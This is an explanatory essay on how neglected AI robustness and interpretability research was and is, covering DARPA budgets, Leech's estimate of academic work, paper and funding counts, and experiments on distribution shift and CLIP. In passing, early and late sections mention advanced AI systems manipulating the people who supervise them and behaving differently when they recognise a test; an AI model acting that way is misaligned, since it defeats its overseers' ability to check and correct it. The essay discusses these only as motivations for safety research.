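DARPA wanted explanations that would help soldiers and analysts use a system, and planned to judge them accordingly. Gunning listed users' ratings of an explanation's clarity and usefulness, how well users could predict what the system would do, whether their work improved, and whether they trusted the system appropriately. Identifying and correcting the system's errors appeared under "extra credit".

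Some of this bears on catastrophic risk, because a supervisor who can predict what a powerful system will do next is better able to stop it. But users may find an explanation clear and useful even when it misdescribes what happens inside the model. User ratings would therefore be a poor defence against the systems that worried Taylor and colleagues, which might manipulate the people supervising them.

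DARPA's call also allowed very different technical approaches. One was to change deep learning so that networks learn features people can understand. Another was to build models with a simpler or more causal structure. A third treated the model as a black box, varying its inputs and fitting a simpler model to the results. The first has more in common with mechanistic interpretability, while the third could produce a convincing account without looking inside the model. The budget combines money for all three in one line, so it doesn't show how much went to research that a safety researcher would have chosen.

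### Government money for robustness

Assured Autonomy came closer to what Amodei and colleagues had asked for. DARPA said that existing methods for testing and verifying autonomous systems worked only for systems that do not learn and that operate in well-understood environments. It wanted ways to guarantee that learning systems would stay safe in uncertain environments. Its plans for 2020 included out-of-distribution detection, in the form of monitors that detect when operating conditions drift from the training data.

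The programme received nothing in fiscal 2017 and $15.7 million in 2018, about 25 times the $610,000 total of Farquhar's eight entries for 2016. Its technical problem is much the same as the one on the safety researchers' list, but DARPA's stated purpose was to let the military deploy such systems faster and more efficiently. A critic could reasonably object that this speeds up the use of systems nobody fully understands.

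DARPA had been paying for narrower kinds of robustness before then. Its budget for 2018 describes a programme that in 2016 was finishing its work on transcribing speech despite distortion, echoes and other people talking. This problem is close to the noisy-recordings example in Amodei and colleagues' paper.

Adding other programmes to the robustness total just because they involve "verification" would be a mistake. DARPA spent $10.3 million in fiscal 2017 on software for military vehicles and other devices, partly using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. "Verification" is on Farquhar's list of excluded work, and this programme's spending nearly matches his forecast for all of AI safety. But its main product was a secure operating system, which is very different from proving anything about a neural network.

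These DARPA figures are a minimum for government spending on the two fields. They leave out spending by other governments and by the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic computer science. They also leave out what companies spent on their own research.

### Leech's estimate of academic work

In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate the academic research that counts like Farquhar's leave out. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech 2020) challenges a series of claims about neglect, including Farquhar's, 80,000 Hours' headcount and a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had said in 2016 that any one of the large company buildings along a highway had more resources than all of humanity was spending on AI safety.

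Leech's argument depends on two overlaps. Some research that makes AI systems more capable also makes present systems safer, and some research that makes present systems safer will also help make much more advanced ones safe. Robustness was his standard example of the first overlap, because a system that noise can reliably break is both unsafe and not very capable. He thought transparency was relevant to capability, present safety and the safety of advanced systems, and he called it "a huge academic fad". Transparency was also a core part of six of eleven proposals for aligning advanced AI that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

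He combined the overlaps in a formula for SR, the share of academic AI research that is relevant to long-term safety:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The terms are all fractions:

- C is the share of AI research that works on capabilities.
- S is the share that works on short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety.

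Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the number of people doing relevant work. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then assumed their work was 80% less effective than work aimed explicitly at advanced AI, a discount he set very high for the sake of argument.

Some invented inputs show how the formula behaves. Suppose there are 90,000 researchers, with C = 0.9, CS = 0.05, S = 0.05 and SL = 0.1. Then

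SR = (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.0095

and 90,000 × 0.0095 = 855 people. After the 80% discount they are worth 171 people working directly on the problem, more than the whole of 80,000 Hours' headcount.

The estimate depends heavily on SL, which appears in both halves of the formula. If SL is 0.01 instead of 0.1, it falls from 171 people to 17. Leech acknowledged that if short-term and long-term safety are separate classes of problem, academic work could have almost no relevance. He was highly confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in his particular estimates. The count of academics is from 2020, so it probably overstates how many there were when Karnofsky and Dewey wrote.

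In other respects he was cautious. He left out industry, which published about a tenth as many AI papers as academia, and he counted the best-known academic safety centres as part of the risk-motivated group. He also ignored academia's advantages, such as senior researchers who can train junior ones and access to government-scale funding.

The model also gives a value for s, the useful share of mainstream effort. With the same invented inputs, 9.5% of the 90,000 researchers, or 8,550, do work related to short-term safety. The 171 are 2% of those 8,550, so s = 0.02.

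### Objections to the estimate

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied under Leech's post that he gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought it more likely that the work of people with other aims should be discounted further, because aligning advanced AI probably needs focused attention and those people would not help much with some of the core problems. He guessed that researchers motivated by AI risk did about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

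If 100 risk-motivated people did 70% of the useful work, everyone else's contribution was worth about 43 such people. Spread over the 855 researchers in the invented example, that implies a discount of 95%, compared with the 80% Leech used. Shlegeris's guess still leaves 30% of the useful work outside the usual counts.

Shlegeris also questioned Leech's examples. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, then named two pieces of risk-motivated work from 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech answered that the nine were just the ones he happened to come across. A better test would sample research from both groups and ask informed judges to rate it without knowing which group produced it. Leech was keen to replace his headcount with almost any measure of productivity on the real problem.

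Commenters disagreed widely about how much motive matters. One thought that not knowing about catastrophic risk might make someone's work only 10% less useful, but would not have been too surprised if the figure were 98%. A later commenter, who was helping hospitals try out AI models in radiology, said that distribution shift was a huge problem for every major company deploying machine learning, and that the commercial incentive to solve it was enormous. He believed that over 90% of research on explanations had very little value for understanding how models work mechanistically. If he was right, s could be much higher for robustness than for interpretability, and a single value for both fields would be misleading.

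Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepted Leech's central point but doubted that it changed much, because most causes receive indirect help from people working on something else. Counting this help makes AI safety look worse than another cause only if AI safety receives relatively more of it. Todd thought it probably does receive relatively more than climate change, since indirect help makes more difference to causes that look very small, but it might not when compared with another tiny field.

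That is a good answer for a donor choosing between causes, but whether robustness research was neglected depends on how much useful work existed, regardless of other fields. Leech similarly replied that people working on safety need to know whether thousands of other researchers are about to join them. He agreed that his estimate should probably not change the priority of AI safety as a cause, since the field was still extremely small compared with the investment in making AI more capable. He concluded after the discussion that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

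Another commenter argued that totals are inadequate because only some kinds of AI safety work can substitute for one another. If a safe system needs both robustness and the right goals, a great deal of work on robustness will not make up for a lack of work on goals.

### Which claim the numbers support

The counts support the claim that funders and researchers worried about catastrophe were spending very little on robustness and interpretability. In 2016 they spent about $0.6 million on the two fields, or at most about $2.1 million if all of DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety work is included. They spent most of their money elsewhere.

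How much the mainstream money changes this depends on s, the share of it that was as useful for safety as risk-motivated spending. In 2017, DARPA's $11.09 million for explainable AI would have matched the $540,000 in Farquhar's eight entries if s was about 5%. Counting all of DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety budgets raises that threshold to about 22%. With s = 0.02, the value in the invented example, DARPA's programme was worth about $220,000, and with Shlegeris's larger discount it was worth about $55,000. On those assumptions, Karnofsky's narrower claim easily holds when this one programme is counted, although at s = 0.02 only $27 million of mainstream money from all sources would equal the $540,000.

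The broader claim, that hardly anyone was paying for this research, was already doubtful for robustness in 2016, given the literature that Amodei and colleagues described. It was somewhat more defensible for interpretability that year, when DARPA had not yet started spending. By fiscal 2018, DARPA was spending $33 million a year on its two programmes, and the claim was wrong for both fields.

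## How far the two fields have grown

The number of research papers on robustness began to grow at about the time DARPA's programmes started. Toner and Acharya (2022) traced this growth for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. The groups of papers they examined contain almost nothing on robustness from before 2014. Output rose slowly from about 2015 and quickly from about 2017. Interpretability research also grew fast in the second half of the decade, so Karnofsky made his case shortly before both literatures began to grow quickly.

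Toner and Acharya used a map of science that clusters papers by which ones cite each other. They drew keywords from three summaries of safety research, including Open Philanthropy's list of topics for its AI fellows. They found 42 clusters that consisted mostly of AI papers and had at least one of the keywords in 5% or more of their papers. After reading titles and sampling abstracts, they dropped every cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Five of the remaining clusters cover the two fields.

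| Field | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 |

The last column is the size of each cluster multiplied by the share of sampled papers that Toner and Acharya judged relevant. They give that share to within about ten percentage points. They found interpretability much harder to judge than robustness. For example, they left out a cluster on language processing because only about 16% of its papers seemed relevant, but called that estimate especially tentative because papers on how models represent language were hard to classify.

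Of the 6,154 robustness papers, 4,406 are in a cluster devoted almost entirely to adversarial examples, such as the altered panda in Dewey's talk. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their keywords because researchers use the term in so many areas of machine learning. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* had a similar difficulty with the word "robustness", which is used across much of AI research. The count therefore gives little idea of how many people worked on the problem of the pneumonia classifier in a new hospital, although that was the kind of robustness Amodei and colleagues had listed.

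Toner and Acharya suggested that the prestige of research on adversarial examples may have left related problems relatively neglected. If so, a funder in 2021 could have been right to think that an important part of robustness research had too few researchers, even though the field had produced thousands of papers.

### Newer counts and what they include

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) sets out a much broader definition in *How we define AI safety tools*. It counts research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That covers distribution shift, adversarial inputs and explainability, as well as bias, monitoring and the training of users. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO built a classifier to imitate their judgements across the English-language literature.

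ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Output roughly quadrupled over that period (up 312%), but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. An earlier edition also found a 2% share, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole more than doubled from 2017 to 2022. If it grew at a roughly similar rate while safety research quadrupled, safety's share must have risen considerably. The 2% figure is probably an average over several years, which would hide the rise.

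Two other counts cover papers accepted by leading AI conferences. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. It counted 329 in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. At the four general-purpose conferences, these papers have made up around 8% of accepted papers since 2019.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers three of those four conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 55,794 papers by title and abstract. The safety class includes work on misalignment and the most advanced models, while explainable AI and general reliability go into another class. On this definition, safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of the total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

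| Count | What it includes | Period | Growth in papers | Share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Broad safety, including explainability and bias | 2018–2023 | 4 times | About 2% |
| Stanford HAI | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | 2019–2025 | 5 times | Flat at about 8% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Misalignment and frontier models | 2019–2026 | 110 times | 0.3% to 8.3% |

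The share of relevant work at largely the same conferences either stayed flat or rose more than twentyfold, depending on what counts as relevant. The steep rise is partly real, because several kinds of work in the safety class, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, hardly existed in 2019.

However, the starting figure of nine papers looks too low. Toner and Acharya found thousands of papers on adversarial examples by 2021, many from around 2019, yet *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts only 298 on adversarial robustness for the whole period. The classifier probably did not count most of the older work, which dealt with image recognition, as safety research. If it does count similar attacks on chatbots, some of the growth comes from a change in which models researchers attack.

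### Interpretability and robustness separately

In that count, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The count includes 657 papers on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness over all eight years. Adding the 286 papers on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, brings the robustness total to 584. The count has no separate category for distribution shift.

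Stanford HAI counts transparency and explainability papers together, and found 134 in 2020 and 405 in 2025. The number tripled, but it was 27% of responsible AI papers in both years. Since responsible AI also kept a steady share of papers at the main conferences, explainability seems to have grown only about as fast as the conferences overall. The count also fell from 393 in 2023 to 355 in 2024.

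Over the same five years, the number of papers on security and safety rose from 168 to 641, and their share of all responsible AI papers rose from 34% to 42%. Stanford HAI defines robustness as a different aspect of responsible AI but does not track papers on it separately, so these figures don't measure the growth of robustness research.

Most of the evidence that interpretability has grown faster than the rest of AI therefore comes from the narrower count, which excludes explainable AI. This is consistent with a shift within the field from explaining decisions to users towards studying the internals of large models, but neither count measures mechanistic interpretability separately.

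### Grants for safety research

Philanthropic funding has grown much faster than Farquhar's figures from the mid-2010s suggested it would. He forecast $10.5 million for all of AI safety in 2017. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of funders' own and estimated figures, puts Coefficient Giving's donations at $400 million in 2025 and a projected $1 billion in 2026. It lists Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, at $60 million in 2025 and a projected $350 million in 2026.

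These totals are not broken down by field of research. They are also hard to compare with older figures, because what funders count as AI safety varies. Earlier tallies from grant databases put Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding at about $46 million in 2023 and $64 million in 2024. A rise from $64 million to $400 million in one year is possible, but part of it is probably because the tallies include different things. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its giving to all causes rose by just over half that year.

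Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) gives the best view of what a risk-motivated funder wants from the two fields. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on technical safety research, and more if the applications were good enough. Seven of the 21 research areas it listed come under model transparency, including probes that monitor a model's internal activity and benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods. Five come under adversarial machine learning, including new ways to make a model misbehave and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from it.

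There is no reason to think that Open Philanthropy divided the $40 million evenly among the areas, which would have given transparency about $13.3 million and adversarial work about $9.5 million. It starred the areas it was especially eager to fund, including four of the five adversarial areas but only one of the seven on transparency. It also set a high bar for proposals to design more transparent kinds of model.

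Even so, the scale has clearly changed. An even split gives the two fields $22.9 million, about 37 times the $610,000 spent in 2016 across Farquhar's eight entries. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a single funder's plan for grants that could last two years and the second is an estimate of one year's spending. The call also concerned a particular kind of robustness. Open Philanthropy was looking for inputs that make a capable system pursue something its developers tried to prevent, which is a very different problem from a classifier that does badly at a new hospital.

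Governments have also entered the field. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large general-purpose models. The taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which mainly tests such models. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million over 2023 and 2024 for research on safe learning systems. Its programme covers both robustness, meaning systems that cope with unfamiliar conditions, and interpretability, meaning ways to inspect a model's internal logic. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of that money, so a single grant could be both mainstream and risk-motivated.

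### People and companies

80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe. By 2025, estimates based largely on organisations' websites totalled about 620 full-time posts in technical safety, roughly double the 2022 figure. The number has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, fast enough to double in a little under four years.

About 120 of these posts, or a fifth, are at organisations whose main subject is interpretability. Forty are at Anthropic and 29 are at Goodfire, a company that started in 2024 and sells interpretability tools. Each organisation has only one label, so the 120 exclude people who study interpretability at Google DeepMind or in a mixed university group. They also include any of the 40 Anthropic staff who work on something else. Robustness has no label of its own and is grouped with several other subjects in a miscellaneous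 category.

The total is probably too low. A member of one Berkeley research centre said it had about 18 technical safety staff, while the list had 10, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. More importantly, the list covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety or have a team that does. Like Farquhar's budget, it would therefore miss almost everyone who works on distribution shift for a hospital or a carmaker.

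ETO's *AI safety* gives some idea of how many such people there are. It lists the companies that published the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024, on the broad definition. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and industrial equipment, published 93, more than the chip designer Nvidia. Articles with an American author number 11,829, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Hundreds of full-time staff could have written only a small part of these.

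Companies also spend heavily on putting such work into practice. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. For one company, $25 million is nearly four times what Farquhar counted for all of AI safety in 2016. However, the money also pays for lawyers and purchased software, and the survey does not separate out research.

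### Growth, share and ratio

Whether the two fields are less neglected than they were depends on whether one measures their absolute growth, their share of AI research, or their size relative to spending on AI development, which creates the systems they are supposed to make safe.

The number of papers in a field can grow without its share of AI research growing. In the Stanford figures, the number of explainability papers tripled, but their share of AI research probably stayed about the same.

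The capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, much of which goes on data centres for AI, is a convenient measure to use for the ratio. Tom's Hardware reported that the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). These figures leave out salaries and every other company, and include some data centres that have little to do with AI.

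Nine funders in *AI safety funder bulletin* have figures for both 2025 and 2026, including three that gave nothing in 2025. Together they gave $541 million in 2025 and expect to give $1.78 billion in 2026. That is $1.32 for every $1,000 of the four companies' capital spending in 2025 and $2.46 in 2026. The ratio nearly doubles, but some of the money may be counted twice if one funder gives through another, and the plans for 2026 may not work out.

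Philanthropic money is growing faster than the companies' capital spending, but the number of people who could use it is probably growing more slowly. The 620 people working in technical safety in 2025 amount to about 1.5 for every $1 billion of capital spending. If their number grows by its usual 21% in 2026, there will be about 750, or 1.0 for every $1 billion. Karnofsky described a similar shortage in 2016, when he had more money than projects or staff time to use it.

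| Measure | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute growth | Explainability papers, 2020 to 2025 | 134 to 405 |
| Share of research | Explainability as a share of responsible AI papers, 2020 to 2025 | 27% to 27% |
| Ratio to investment | Safety grants per $1,000 of capital spending, 2025 to 2026 | $1.32 to $2.46 |
| Ratio to investment | Technical safety staff per $1 billion, 2025 to 2026 | 1.5 to 1.0 |

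Absolute growth matters most to a donor because, in the earlier notation, an extra dollar is worth k/R, where R is the amount of useful work. If R for the two fields grew 37-fold, as the rough comparison with 2016 suggests, an extra dollar would buy a thirty-seventh as much as it did then. With the square-root returns that may apply to young fields, it would buy about a sixth as much.

Both results assume that k has stayed the same, but it may well have risen. Safety work does more good if AI systems are more powerful and failures would do more harm, and progress may come more easily now that researchers can experiment on large language models. If the danger grows with investment in AI, the ratio matters as well as the total, because a field can be more crowded than it used to be and still fall behind the systems it studies.

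### Research by purpose

None of these series separates robustness or interpretability research aimed at preventing catastrophe (R_risk) from work done for other reasons (R_main), so they show that the two fields grew but not how much of the growth was in each category.

Citations suggest that the two kinds of work had separate readers for some time. Toner and Acharya found "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in a cluster about the risks and future of AI, where it was the second most cited work, after Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*. It was in none of the robustness clusters, even though one of its five problems was robustness to changed conditions. People who wrote about adversarial examples apparently did not rely on it much.

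The European Union came a close second to the United States in interpretability research, and Toner and Acharya suggested that its 2016 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, contributed to this. The law refers to a right to an explanation of how an organisation has processed someone's data. Researchers responding to it would mostly be trying to explain decisions to the people affected, which is useful to a loan applicant but may do little to reveal what a powerful model is planning.

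*How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closest to counting papers by purpose. It searched the papers for links to known safety organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. Risk-motivated institutions therefore support far more research than they used to, but most of the growth has come from people outside them. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder.

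A link to an institution is a poor guide to purpose, though. A Google DeepMind paper on robustness may serve a product, and a professor without a safety grant may be very worried about catastrophe. The search also missed an estimated 10% of links, and the 16% covers all kinds of safety research together. Scoring each paper by how much it matters for catastrophic risk, whatever its author had in mind, would be more direct and would come close to measuring s, the useful share of mainstream work. The project did not include such a score because language models were bad at assigning one and human judges sometimes contradicted each other.

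## Experiments on robustness: new methods against larger models

Experiments, unlike counts of papers, can show whether robustness research made models more robust. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wanted models that often perform well in new conditions and detect when they are performing badly. Researchers have since measured large gains in performance under new conditions, though mostly from broader training data rather than from methods designed to improve robustness. Their results on detecting poor performance are weaker, especially for the kind of failure that worries safety researchers most.

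### Methods built for unseen domains

Domain generalization is the laboratory version of the new-hospital problem. Researchers train a model on data from several sources, or domains, and test it on a domain it has not seen, such as training on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then testing on sketches. Ordinary training pools all the examples and minimises the average error. Researchers have also designed specialised methods to find patterns that stay the same across the training domains, in the hope that these will also hold in a new one. One such method, CORAL, trains the network to represent images from every domain with matching means and covariances.

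By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty such methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that differences in data, networks and tuning made the results hard to compare. Tuning was a particular problem because every method has settings that a developer must choose, such as how strongly to enforce similarity between domains. A developer who picks the settings that score best on the test domain is using information that would not be available in practice, and some papers did not explain how their settings had been chosen.

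Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods under the same conditions on seven image datasets. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in all. They also compared three rules for choosing the settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
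|---|---|---|
| Examples held back from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) |

These are average accuracies on the unseen domains. No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point under any of the rules, and some did much worse on particular collections.

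Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on all four collections where they compared the two, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They thought the likely reasons were a larger network, random variations of the training images, careful tuning and, on one collection, more training data. All of these also improve accuracy on familiar data. Some specialised methods had probably looked good because researchers had compared them with a weak version of ordinary training.

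One exception was a collection of coloured handwritten digits, in which the relation between the image and the correct answer changes from one domain to another, as in the example of the new virus. A method called invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% on this collection, against 58.5% for ordinary training, but only when the researchers chose its settings using examples from the test domain. When they used the training domains instead, it scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. The method could produce a better model, but a developer without correct answers from the new domain could not tell which settings would do so. Amodei and colleagues had worried about this lack of correct answers.

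Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not claim that the specialised methods could never work, and they questioned whether their own test was realistic, since somebody who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some cartoons to train on. They suggested studying medical images from different hospitals, or driving in different cities. Later that year, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of shifts that arise in real applications. One task is to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Another is to identify animals photographed by cameras in new locations. A third uses satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing.

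### Separating robustness from accuracy

A model that is more accurate on familiar data usually does better on shifted data too. A higher score under shift may therefore just mean a better model, and researchers who want to know whether a method adds robustness have to remove this effect. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did so with a quantity they called effective robustness. They first plotted the two accuracies of many ordinary models and fitted a curve, β, which gives the accuracy to expect under shift from a model's standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is the difference between its actual and expected accuracy:

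ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

Suppose ordinary models always lose ten percentage points under some shift, so that β(x) = x − 10. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted test, but an ordinary model that matched B on the standard test would have scored 80% on the shifted one. B's effective robustness is therefore 76 − 80 = −4 points, while A's is 75 − 70 = +5 points.

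A method that produces high effective robustness may still not be useful, because it can lower accuracy under shift. If A's developers had started with an ordinary model that scored 88% and 78%, their method would have raised effective robustness from 0 to 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 3 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, which would be −3 points in this example. They wanted both measures to be positive.

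"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. All the models classified photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection with about 1.2 million training images. Developers had tried to make 86 of the models more robust, for example by training them on distorted or adversarial images. Most of these methods did not help with natural shifts, such as new photographs from a different source. Models that coped well with artificial changes like added noise were often no better than expected on natural ones.

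Adversarially trained models were a partial exception. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one test that compared neighbouring video frames. However, for a common type of network, relative robustness on the same test averaged −8.5 points. Adversarial training had made the models more consistent but much less accurate.

If robustness to artificial changes rarely carries over to natural ones, the thousands of papers on adversarial examples that Toner and Acharya found probably did little to help a classifier trained at one hospital work at another, although they may have been useful for security.

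Training on more diverse data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and in 2020 the gains were small. Effective robustness was 2.1 points for a model trained on 11,000 image categories and 1.5 points for models trained on a billion Instagram pictures. It was slightly negative for a model trained on 300 million images, so quantity alone was not enough. Taori and colleagues thought that solving the problem would probably require new algorithmic ideas.

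### How far ordinary progress goes

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy under shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from decades-old statistical methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other. For several shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for more than 99% of the variation between models on new versions of a standard set of small images, and 98% on the satellite images in WILDS. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line but not above it.

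The fit is closest after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the line is

Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) = a × Φ⁻¹(acc_standard) + b

With the invented values a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model that scores 90% on familiar data scores about 78% under shift, one that scores 95% scores about 87%, and one that scores 99% scores about 97%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 2 without anybody working on robustness. A company that improves its product for ordinary reasons may therefore get much of the robustness its customers need.

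The rule failed on the hospital task in WILDS. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on tissue from a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A hospital would learn very little about such a model from its accuracy elsewhere. The line also fit poorly for the wildlife cameras, where it explained only 54% of the variation among models trained from scratch.

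Higher accuracy on familiar data can even come with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that errors in the training data, combined with irrelevant features that a model can pick up, are enough to produce this effect. Zech and colleagues' chest X-ray network had shown a milder version, improving on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but not on those from Indiana.

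Miller and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation that suggests when to expect the line. They modelled two classes of data as clouds of points, and a shift as a movement of the clouds in a random direction. If a simple classifier does not depend on that direction, its accuracies before and after the shift stay close to a line, and the deviation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction.

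The second case is closer to the concerns about advanced AI. A change of camera or year does not depend on what a particular model has learned, whereas an attacker looks for changes that exploit the model. A model that can distinguish a test from real use may also behave differently in the two. Evidence from thousands of image classifiers gives little reason to expect a linear relationship when there is an attacker or when the model can recognize tests.

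### CLIP and the value of broader data

The large improvement came in 2021 with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. Users can apply it to a new classification task by describing the categories in words, without training it on examples of that task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that CLIP models used this way reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%.

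One of those shifts comes from ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on both sets. Most models trained on ImageNet lose 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new set, while CLIP models lose 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that no earlier algorithm had improved robustness on this test, despite years of intensive research.

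CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes:

- **The amount of data.** Earlier experiments had already made this unlikely. Training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness about the same.
- **Learning from language.** The researchers recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on the captions and others on ordinary category labels, using the same images. The caption models were no more robust.
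- **The wording of the categories.** They tried more than a hundred variations in how they described the categories to CLIP. Some wordings changed its accuracy, but none explained its robustness.
- **The training objective.** CLIP learns by matching related pairs and separating unrelated ones. Other models that learned in a similar way from ImageNet had little or no effective robustness.
- **The variety of the images.** This was the only explanation left, and a further experiment supported it.

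For that experiment they took about 15 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and trained a model on the images alone. They then used the captions only to find category names, which labeled 11% of the images. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The simpler model had similar effective robustness without learning from full captions, which suggests that the robustness comes from the images.

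Taori and colleagues were therefore right that diverse data helps, but probably too pessimistic about how much it could help without a new approach to robustness. The result also complicates the argument about neglect, because the biggest gain on these tests came from a project to build a generally useful vision model, which is mainstream research by most definitions. But Open Philanthropy, a risk-motivated funder, partly funded the work by Fang and colleagues that helped to explain the gain. Percy Liang and Aditi Raghunathan, who co-wrote *Accuracy on the Line*, had also received its support.

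*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that further training on ImageNet makes CLIP models less robust, although they remain more robust than models trained on ImageNet alone. A company that adapts a broad model to its own task may lose some of that robustness. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, on tests other than natural distribution shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models.

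### Did CLIP really meet anything new?

Variety in the training data could help because a model that has seen many kinds of image learns features that work on kinds it has never seen, or only because the training data includes the kinds of image in the test. The experiments of Fang and colleagues do not distinguish between these explanations, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

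*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested the second possibility. Several of the standard tests use drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects. Renditions are a new domain for a model trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, but they are common on the web. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to recognise renditions, and applied it to 200 million web images. At least 7.9% of these, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of the images in ImageNet.

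Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had identified as natural. This model did noticeably worse on renditions than a CLIP model trained on the unfiltered collection. They concluded that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains. An earlier study had removed only close copies of the test images and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions.

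A company can reasonably reply that it doesn't care whether its model generalised to drawings or saw millions of them in training, because customers benefit either way if the model recognises drawings. Broad data makes many unfamiliar conditions familiar, which probably prevents a lot of ordinary failures.

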